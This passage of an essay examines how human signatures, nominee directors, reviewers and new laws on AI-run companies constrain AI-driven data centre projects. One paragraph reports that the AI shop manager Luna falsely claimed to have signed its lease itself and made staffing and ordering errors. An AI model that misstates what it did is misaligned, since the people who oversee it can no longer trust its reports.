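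In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), the majority of Maine's Supreme Judicial Court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but let the trial court's modest penalty stand. The dissenting judge pointed out that the affidavit had left out an agreement changing the terms of the loan, an error a careful reader might have caught. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC for the same conduct in 2006, but GMAC evidently continued it.

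Publicity had a much greater effect. GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In February 2012, Ally and four other large mortgage companies agreed to pay for $25 billion of relief and penalties to settle claims over robo-signing and several other abuses. The settlement's new standards required the companies to review certain documents before filing them, according to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). An independent monitor could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and up to $5 million for some repeat violations.

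Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents at JPMorgan Chase, testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica. Such secondhand knowledge is a poor basis for an affidavit, but it is close to what EPA requires for permit applications, where an officer vouches only for the process. So whether an officer may sign an AI system's work unread depends heavily on the form's wording. Stephan's documents would probably have failed EPA's test too, because his staff had not checked the facts either.

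### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is supposed to look at the patient's records and use medical judgement. At the insurer Cigna, a program compared each diagnosis with the tests the company considered appropriate for it, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees and internal records described in a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum.

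In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in that time. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have required about 75 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

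One of the claims Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled them both seven months after the test. Most patients give up sooner, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal.

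Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. A former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the system, but Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. California has since passed a law requiring that a licensed clinician, not software, decide whether care is medically necessary.

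The program was a simple matching list, much cruder than a current AI system. A better program would make fewer wrong denials, but 1.2 seconds would still be too short for a medical review.

### One director, a thousand companies

A nominee director lends their name to a company that somebody else runs. The arrangement can be legal, and some owners use it for privacy. But under company law a director is supposed to supervise the business, and creditors and police expect to find someone they can hold responsible for it.

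*Secrecy for Sale* (2012), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), identified 28 nominees who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. According to a report carried by KUNC (2012), one of them, Sarah Petre-Mears, controlled more than 1,200 on paper. If she had split a 2,000-hour working year equally among them, each company would have had an hour and 40 minutes of her time. In practice, a courier brought her batches of papers, which she signed for cash.

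Britain had supposedly ended this trade in 1999, when the government went to court to disqualify a nominee director from the Channel island of Sark. The judge warned that the courts would not tolerate directors who took on so many companies and then abandoned all responsibility. ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* describes how the Sark nominees moved to Cyprus, Dubai, Nevis and elsewhere, and carried on. One group of eight people had been directors of 3,613 British companies and 1,830 in the British Virgin Islands.

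Singapore has been tougher on nominee directors. Every company there needs at least one director who ordinarily lives in the country, so foreign owners pay residents to take the post. The Singapore Police Force (2021) described a nominee who was fined S$4,000 after giving his client full control of a company, including its bank account. Another nominee was sentenced to 16 days in prison in 2024 and barred from being a director for five years, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Resident Director Sentenced To 16 Days’ Imprisonment* (2024).

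The High Court went further in the 2025 case of Zheng Jia, an accountant who had been a director of 384 companies. He had also recruited an employee, Er, as director of 186 companies for S$1,400 a month, or about S$7.50 per company. Zheng told Er he only had to sign the registration and banking papers. Scammers then moved more than US$2.1 million through the accounts of one of Er's companies. Er was fined S$4,000, and Zheng was sentenced to ten months in prison. Rahmat Lim's *Revised sentencing framework sets imprisonment as default punishment for nominee directors* (2025) explains that nominees who neglect their duties should now expect prison unless they can show why it should not apply.

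The court will also consider how far a director investigated the client and monitored the company's bank account. An AI system could help an honest director do both, and so supervise more companies properly. But the court objected to directors who took the job intending to do nothing, and using software wouldn't answer that objection.

### AI systems that hire people

The software engineers Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The website lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The customer, or the customer's AI agent, describes the task and the proof required, then chooses a worker. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the proof. JURIST's examples of tasks include checking that a shop exists and watering a tree that looks dry.

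RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 public job listings on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, and bots can use the ordinary website, so nobody knows exactly how many listings came from AI agents. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed that no worker had filled the job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

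By the end of May the market was larger, but most customers still appeared to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, of which customers had cancelled 531. Removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts left 779. Only 72 of these were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and they came from 20 account names. But the labels are unreliable. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had found that all 99 listings posted through software channels were labelled "human".

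A data centre developer could hire a stranger online to photograph a substation or deliver papers to a county office. Some legal roles already work much like this. A notary, for example, performs one act for a customer and needs no connection with the customer's business. But the stormwater rules require a corporate officer or an authorised manager to sign, and hiring someone for an hour doesn't give them either position.

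The employer's duties are also unsettled. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who the employer is if an AI agent sends a gig worker to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. According to JURIST, a worker is more likely to count as an employee when the instructions leave little room for judgement, as instructions from a program often do.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, avoided that question by employing the staff itself. In 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by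 phone and decided whom to hire.

Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and ordinary legal protection. At a similarly run café, the lead AI agent handled hiring a barista, from the advertisement to the job offer. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That is roughly true of their daily operations, but Andon Labs decided to open the shop and signed the lease.

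PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna got that last fact wrong, claiming it had signed the lease itself when the law required a human notary. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after a mix-up with a website's country menu, made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so a shop opened today would probably have fewer of these problems. It would still need a company to sign the lease and employ the staff.

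### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

A reviewer who reads everything may still trust the software too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

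Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported a more encouraging case in 2020. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program's risk scores to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. It probably helped that they could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records.

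The two results are compatible if reviewers do best when they have both expertise and strong evidence of their own. An officer signing ERCOT's form can check it against the land deed and may well notice an error in the acreage. The same officer has little to check a forecast of the campus's 2030 power demand against, and will probably accept the software's number.

Better software makes careful review harder to sustain. Someone who has read a thousand documents without finding an error will start to skim, whereas an error in every tenth document would give them a reason to keep looking. Skimming probably does little harm if the software is nearly always right and the law requires only accurate paperwork. It matters more where the law also requires someone to decide whether the company should make the promise at all, since an accurate application can still be a bad idea.

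### What makes a proxy careful

The threat of punishment works only if somebody finds out. Stephan signed for years before his testimony became a scandal, and Zheng was charged after scammers had used the companies' bank accounts. If someone signs a data centre's permit application without reading it and it happens to be accurate, there may never be an investigation. An engineer who seals work they didn't supervise risks losing their licence even if the work is accurate.

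The person who organises the signing may face the heavier penalty, as Zheng did. In 2013 an American court sentenced Lorraine Brown, who had run a company that mass-produced mortgage documents, to five years in prison. An executive who told junior staff to approve everything an AI system wrote could not safely assume that only the staff would be liable.

Some rules concern whoever is in control, not just the signatory. British company law, for example, recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow. American banks' checks on new corporate customers and the export rules on chips have a similar aim.

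These rules assume there is a person or company to find. If an AI system makes the choices, an investigator will reach whoever deployed it, but they may not have known about the decision. JURIST raises the same difficulty for criminal law, which usually requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. An AI agent with a broad goal could give a worker an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote, read or expected. The user might still be liable for careless supervision, but that is a different and often lesser offence.

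A proxy can also refuse to sign. The lawyer for Jesse Hester, one of the nominees from Sark, told ICIJ that his client was a genuine director because he could refuse to sign documents, could change who controlled the bank account and could resign. Those are sensible tests, but they prove little about a nominee who never uses these powers. The incentives an employer sets also matter. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had handled, which gave them little encouragement to stop and open a file.

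### Which signatures a proxy can give

Suppose the example campus needs 300 signatures in total. At Stephan's pace, one officer could sign everything in five hours. If each document takes an hour to read and question, the work takes 300 hours, or about two weeks for four officers. The developer of a $32 billion campus can easily afford that, so it has little reason to let the documents go unread.

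An officer's signature generally satisfies the law if the officer understands the document and is free to refuse to sign it, even if an AI system wrote every word. Drawings need a licensed engineer's signature instead. Results vary for the other two arrangements.

| Signature | Someone at the company signs it unread | An AI system hires a stranger to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer order | Satisfies the law, which requires no reading | Works only if the company has given the stranger authority |
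| Application to export chips | Satisfies the filing rule, but a false statement is still illegal | Can work, with the exporter's written authority |
| Stormwater application | Satisfies the law if the officer has set up a sound process and questioned the people in it | Fails, because the stranger is not an officer or manager |
| ERCOT's sworn form | Satisfies only the form, since the officer has no real belief to swear to | Satisfies only the form, even if the company grants authority |
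| Application to export arms | Fails if the official has no real power to investigate and refuse | Fails, because the official must be an employee |
| Sealed engineering drawings | Fails, and may cost the engineer's licence | Fails unless the stranger is a licensed engineer who takes charge of the design |

A registered director who does no supervising also satisfies only the form of the law, and in Singapore commits a crime.

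The developer cannot supply a proxy to cast a council's zoning vote or to decide on an export licence at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It doesn't appoint the officials who make these decisions, can't replace one who refuses, and would commit a crime if it paid one to agree.

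## Laws that let an AI act in its own name, and laws that forbid it

A developer that wanted to do without human signatories would need a company that software can legally run. A Delaware corporation wouldn't qualify, because its directors must be natural persons. A limited liability company (LLC) is more promising, because its owners, called members, can write most of its rules in a private operating agreement.

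### Running an LLC without people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an LLC could be left under the control of software. A person forms the company and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The person gives the company some money and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, and nobody is left to change the agreement.

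Under the model LLC statute that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would have a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed Bayern's reading in 2019, and no court seems to have settled the point. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company alone.

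Delaware's LLC law is less helpful to Bayern's plan because an LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless someone steps in to continue it. According to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI system probably could not start an LLC there because the state's rules have various "human touches".

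An AI agent called Manfred was reported in May 2026 to have formed its own company. Software can do the clerical work, such as choosing a name, filling in the state's form and paying the fee. But a company that wants a federal tax number has to name a "responsible party" to the Internal Revenue Service. Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be a human who controls the company or its assets. If Manfred's company has a valid tax number, its application must have listed a human, most likely the developer or someone working with the developer. The IRS would then regard that person as controlling the company, even if Manfred did the paperwork.

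### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware officials want to test companies that AI systems openly manage. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The company would be the legal person, and its manager would have to be an AI agent. The bill would also make the manager "an agent of the AIC", a legal status that software otherwise lacks.

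Each AIC has a single member, which owns it. The member can be a human or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member dissolves. These rules would block both of Bayern's routes. During the trial only existing Delaware entities could apply, so an individual would first have to set up a company.

| Task | Who does it under the draft |
|---|---|
| Run the business and make contracts | The AI manager, which must keep a signed record of every action |
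| Form the company and sign its state filings | The member, under penalty of perjury |
| Start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights | Only the member |
| Add money when capital runs short | The member |
| Replace a missing AI manager | The member, within 30 days, running the company itself in the meantime |
| Decide to pay out profits | Either |

The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the AI agents could do almost anything a business does, even file lawsuits. The draft is narrower than his description on that point.

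The secretary of state would set a minimum amount of capital. An AIC would have to hold at least that much in cash or securities it could sell quickly, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. If the minimum were $1 million and an AIC owed $40 million for the campus's transformers, it would need more than $41 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash or such securities. The member would have to cover any shortfall, and the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty. The member would not otherwise owe the AIC's debts, unless it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business outside its stated purpose.

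The draft also deals with whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal, the question that divided the judges in *Quoine v B2C2*. A court would presume that the AI and its company know any fact the AI holds or can derive from its training. It would also presume that the AI intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. The first presumption is very broad for a language model trained on much of the internet. For example, an AIC that overpaid for transformers would struggle to argue that it didn't know the usual price.

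Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member's liability is limited, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. It could deal only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. Andon Market, the shop that Luna manages, could not serve ordinary shoppers under that rule.

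The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately, or order the AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The member could appeal to a committee that the secretary of state chairs, but not to a court. Applicants would have to swear that they had the technical means to shut down their AI agent.

The trial programme would last 30 months, and each test at most 24. An AIC registered ten months after the programme opened would have only 20 months left. That would suit a trading or software business much better than a data centre, given the five-year commitments in ERCOT's stricter form. But the draft requires the member to perform any duties that continue after a test ends, or to find someone else who will, so a supplier would probably rely on the member from the start.

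The committee could exempt an AIC from Delaware's own rules and licences if the agency responsible agreed, but it has no power over federal or Texas law. So an AIC could order transformers for the campus from any maker willing to sell to it, but a human would still have to swear to ERCOT's form before a notary.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form gives people harmed by an AI a specific entity to bring claims against. They expect the business to move offshore if the United States doesn't offer one. Both have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would bring the state more revenue. Company taxes and fees already provide about a third of Delaware's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware.

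Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the victim can generally already claim against the person or company using the software, who may have much more money than an AIC. Zeberkiewicz said the incentive to join the trial would be the liability shield. But a company can already get a similar shield by running its software through an ordinary LLC that holds almost no money. An AIC's creditors would be better off than that LLC's if the secretary of state set the minimum high enough and somebody checked the accounts.

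Outsiders might find that hard to judge. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that under the bill, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies send to the regulators.

As of 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it includes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC.

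### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a broader bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Press reports disagree about whether the original text required a human legal representative. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that even the most autonomous format needed one, while iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the original had no such requirement. The bill has separate rules for two kinds of company, and the reports mix them up.

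Article 14 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines the "automated company". A company of any type counts as automated if algorithms or AI agents carry on its business and its ordinary operation needs no employees or other human resources. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for any damage its systems cause. Article 14 does not require a named human to answer for the AI.

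The bill also keeps the usual company structure. Under Article 1, a company needs at least one member, which can be another company. A share company also needs a board of at least one director, and the board's president represents the company. An automated share company could therefore have no staff but would still need a board. The bill forbids anyone to act as a front for a hidden owner and makes those who do liable without limit.

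The other kind is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Article 260 expressly requires natural persons on the body that manages this kind of company. A human promoter is also liable for obligations taken on while setting up the company, although liability to outsiders ends once it is properly registered. According to The Next Web, the company also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

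The original bill required human managers for a DAO. For other automated companies, it relied on the ordinary rules about boards and made nobody specifically responsible for the AI.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that taking an accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make such businesses easier to regulate, since officials would have a named structure to deal with. Registration helps officials find a company, but it doesn't give the company money to cover damage. Article 14 in the text above makes the company liable for the damage with its own assets and sets no special minimum for them.

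The bill stalled for a time before a Senate committee resumed debate in August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised to change the bill. She spoke of "physical" people being responsible for automated companies, but also of a management body with at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. iProfesional took this to mean that either a human or a firm could fill the role.

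The choice matters because, if a firm is enough, one specialist business could take responsibility for thousands of automated companies, much as the nominee directors from Sark did for ordinary ones. That might work if the business had engineers, insurance and the power to stop the software, but a firm that existed only on paper would achieve little.

When Bullrich spoke, the new wording was still under discussion, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. At the last report, neither proposal had become law in Argentina.

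### The A-corp

Delaware's draft and Argentina's bill contain little about which AI is running the company. Unlike a human director, a language model can run as thousands of copies at once, which can exchange information, change their instructions or disappear when a task ends. If one copy cheats a supplier, it isn't obvious what a court should hold responsible, or whether shutting down that copy would achieve anything.

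*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person run by AI systems and owned by humans. A supplier would not need to work out which copy of an AI had placed an order, because the A-corp would owe the money regardless. Investigators could trace an A-corp's actions to its human owners, who would be on record.

The proposal also relies on the AIs' own incentives. An AI that uses the A-corp's money to pursue its goals has a reason to keep out other AIs that would waste the money or provoke a lawsuit. If this works, each A-corp will end up with AIs whose goals are compatible, and a court that fines the company will affect the AIs whose decision led to the fine.

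This is the most speculative part of the idea. It assumes that AI systems have fairly stable goals, that losing money frustrates those goals, and that they can tell which other systems to trust. An agent whose only goal is to finish its current task may not be influenced by what happens to the company next month. Human ownership is useful even if the incentives fail, because an owner can replace the software or close the company. For the Texas campus, an A-corp would still need people to deal with officials, but it could give a transformer maker a customer with assets to claim against.

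### Laws against AI personhood

Some states, by contrast, have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals, natural features and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

Such laws prevent an AI system from owning the campus or owing money for its electrical transformers. They don't obviously prevent it from managing a company that does both, because the company is the legal person. Under Delaware's draft, the AI would have powers as a manager but would own nothing. A state that also wanted to prevent AI management would have to ban it explicitly. In 2025, Ohio legislators proposed a bill that would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

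Delaware is stricter about AI in the professions than about AI in companies. In 2026 it barred the licensing of AI as a nurse or doctor. The two policies are compatible because a failed business deal mostly loses money, and the draft AIC law requires capital to cover the loss, but capital can't make up for a patient's death. A similar bar on licensing AI as an engineer would change little for the campus, because the rules on responsible charge already require a human to seal the drawings.

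### Official decisions by software

None of these company laws affects whether a government official can hand a decision to software. An official can do that only if the law accepts the software's output as a decision.

Since 2017, a general rule in Germany's federal administrative procedure law (section 35a) has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion over the outcome. Discretion here means either choosing what to do once the facts are clear (*Ermessen*) or using the room some laws give officials to judge whether a vague standard applies (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

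If Texas had the same rule, software could probably issue one of the state's standard air permits once a legislature authorised it, because a plant either meets the conditions or doesn't. However capable the software was, it could not decide the zoning change, and federal officials under such a rule could not let it decide whether to license chip exports, because both decisions involve discretion. A city could leave less to discretion by replacing its zoning vote with fixed limits on noise, height and water use, but residents would lose the chance to refuse a project that met them.

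The United States has no general equivalent, though some governments have automated narrow decisions. A 2022 California law requires many cities and counties to use online systems that check plans for home solar panels and issue the permit immediately. A 1-gigawatt campus is much less standard than rooftop panels, but parts of it, such as eight identical buildings, might qualify for similar automated permits.

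An Australian case shows what can happen when the law has not been updated for automation. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter from the tax office giving a lump sum he could pay to clear his debt, apparently including interest. A computer had produced the letter from information an official entered into a template. Pintarich paid the sum, about A$839,000, on time. The tax office then said that it had never decided to cancel the rest of the interest and that he still owed it.

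In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision generally needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. The letter was an outward sign, but no official had considered whether to cancel the interest. Duncan Kerr, dissenting, thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as governments automated more of their work. He also thought it unfair to let an authority disown a letter that any recipient would take to be its decision.

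The ruling concerned one Australian statute and a clumsy template, so it doesn't show that every automated decision is invalid. Australia's migration law, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Without a provision like that, the applicant bears much of the risk. A campus developer that poured concrete in reliance on a software-issued permit could learn a year later that no one had legally granted it.

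### How Utah is handing over prescriptions

Prescribing medicine is among the acts most firmly reserved for licensed professionals, but Utah has begun to let AI systems do a small part of it. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Utah had already let another company's AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Becker's Hospital Review described the new pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

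The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, the doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, the doctor checks only a weekly sample.

In the first of those stages, the patient has to wait for the doctor, so the AI saves the doctor some work but cannot act alone. From the 101st patient, the AI's decision takes effect immediately, and the doctor can only correct it later. Once doctors check only a sample of cases, the number of patients can grow without a matching increase in doctors' time. If the system treated 1,000 patients a week and a doctor checked 5 per cent of them at three minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours a week.

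Utah did this without making the AI a legal person, and its ban on AI personhood still stands. The state permitted one act for one condition, under supervision that it can tighten again. Starting with skin creams makes sense because 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm, such as a serious reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

A state could use the same stages for some of the campus's paperwork. Texas might let software issue stormwater permits for ordinary building sites, with an official approving the first 100, reviewing the next 400 after they are issued and sampling the rest. The state receives plenty of similar applications, and inspectors can visit a site later to check whether the permit was sound. Approvals for gigawatt campuses are harder to hand over this way. A single region may see only a few campuses a year, so the first 100 approvals could take decades, and each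 campus involves different land, neighbours and power lines.

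## Calculating how far the human steps slow growth

Software could write most of the campus's paperwork, but officials and suppliers still have to act on it. How much the human steps slow the project depends on how long each takes and whether other work has to wait for it.

### A schedule for the campus

Suppose the developer already controls a rural site, so it needs no zoning vote, and keeps its chips in Texas, so it needs no export licence. Month 0 is when it starts preparing the documents. The one month allowed for preparing them is a guess. ERCOT (2026) wanted the Batch Zero filings by 10 July, about three weeks after the rules became final, though developers had seen drafts since the spring. The other durations come from public records, and ERCOT's are those it planned before the governor's audit.

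| Task | Months | Where the duration comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing documents | 0 to 1 | A guess |
| Air permit for on-site gas | 1 to 2 | The 22-day permit near San Antonio |
| ERCOT's study | 1 to 10 | Forms due on 10 July 2026, results on 9 April 2027 |
| Signing the connection agreement | 10 to 11 | The 30 days in the state's draft rule |
| Delivery of transformers and similar equipment | 1 to 19 | The 18 months in ERCOT's sworn form |
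| Final stability check, then grid power | 11 to about 19–22 | ERCOT's quarterly calendar |
| Building the first data hall | 1 to 17 | Abilene |
| Building all eight | 1 to 30 | Abilene |

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest finishing date. Here it is the documents followed by construction, which together take 30 months. ERCOT finishes its study and the transformers arrive while crews are still building.

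The construction times come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first building reached full operation by 26 September 2025 and the last two by 1 November 2026. Crusoe (2025) had expected to finish the campus in mid-2026, so it was only about four months late.

ERCOT runs the stability check every three months to see whether the grid can handle the next group of power stations and large loads. According to ERCOT (2026), a project that met the 1 August deadline could receive power in the first quarter of 2027, five to eight months later. On that schedule, the campus would get grid power after its first building is ready, and perhaps after its second, and would run them on gas until then. Abilene had an easier start because its site already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022.

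The audit has delayed ERCOT's part of the schedule. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told regulators in August that it would miss the 9 April date and had no new one, Utility Dive reported. The date had already moved once, from the 29 January given in *PGRR Comments* (2026), a filing on the draft rules. If the study slips by four and a half months, grid power would arrive between months 20 and 27. That delay is the time from the governor's order to the December meeting at which regulators will take up the audit. The campus would still finish in month 30, but up to four buildings might need gas power until grid power arrives.

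This assumes the developer starts building before it knows whether it will get a connection. If it waits for the signed agreement, it finishes in month 40, or about month 45 with the slip. Pillsbury, a law firm, advises developers to treat clearing the audit as a precondition for financing, customer commitments and construction. If a developer's lenders take the same view, it has to wait, however fast its software is.

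### Epoch AI's lead times, and newer sites

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated lead times for AI projects of different sizes, counting from the plan to the use of the result.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
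| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expected this to slow growth because investors would want to see what each increase earned before paying for the next, so a longer lead time would delay every round. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to 2035. It acknowledged that the effect might be half as large, and that investors might find ways to judge a project before it opened.

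Abilene fits the estimates well, at $31.2 billion and two years and five months, but other sites vary a lot. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for construction as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Crusoe is building a campus for Microsoft next door to Abilene. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that land clearing began there in November 2025 and that the first building should open in September 2027. That would be over six months longer than the first building at Abilene took. xAI went ahead with Colossus 2 without waiting for its air permit, and the site went from no working capacity in February 2025 to 946 megawatts in June 2026.

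The slowdown has not yet shown up at the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Sites under construction point to slower growth. The largest site had 1,037 megawatts in October 2026, and the largest under construction should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, a doubling every 17 months. But Epoch AI lists a future site only once construction has started, so a company that breaks ground in 2027 and builds as fast as xAI could still beat the largest site now listed.

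### How much faster decisions or documents would help

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as the rest allows. If a share *a* of the total time goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

The term 1 − *a* is the share of the original time that stays the same, and *a*/*k* is the time still needed for the part that speeds up. However large *k* is, the whole job cannot go more than 1/(1 − *a*) times faster.

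An illustrative project lasts 36 months, with 6 for documents, 12 for decisions and 18 for building, one after another. If documents become instant, *a* is one-sixth and the project goes 1.2 times as fast. The table compares this project with the Texas campus. In the version where the developer waits, the 40 months consist of 1 for documents, 10 for ERCOT's study and the agreement, and 29 for building.

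| What changes | Illustrative project, 36 months | Campus, developer waits, 40 months | Campus, developer builds during the study, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant documents | 1.2 times as fast | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Instant documents, decisions in half the time | 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Instant documents, deliveries and building, decisions unchanged | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Amdahl's formula works only for tasks done in sequence. For the last column, the developer has to find the longest remaining chain after each change. Halving ERCOT's time does nothing there, because the builders were never waiting for ERCOT. In the bottom row they are, and the ten months of decisions become the whole schedule. (If transformers still took 18 months to arrive, the campus would go only 1.7 times as fast.)

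Official decisions take up a larger share of the total time as AI does more of the physical work. They are a minor delay while construction takes over two years, but would become the main one if robots and better designs cut construction to a few months.

### Signing takes hours, waiting takes months

Signing takes up very little of those ten months. At an hour per signature, a project that needs 200 signatures uses 10 per cent of one person's 2,000-hour working year, and one that needs the 300 assumed earlier uses 15 per cent. At 200 signatures per project, about 30 full-time signatories could handle all of the roughly 300 projects in Batch Zero, so developers are unlikely to run short of people to sign.

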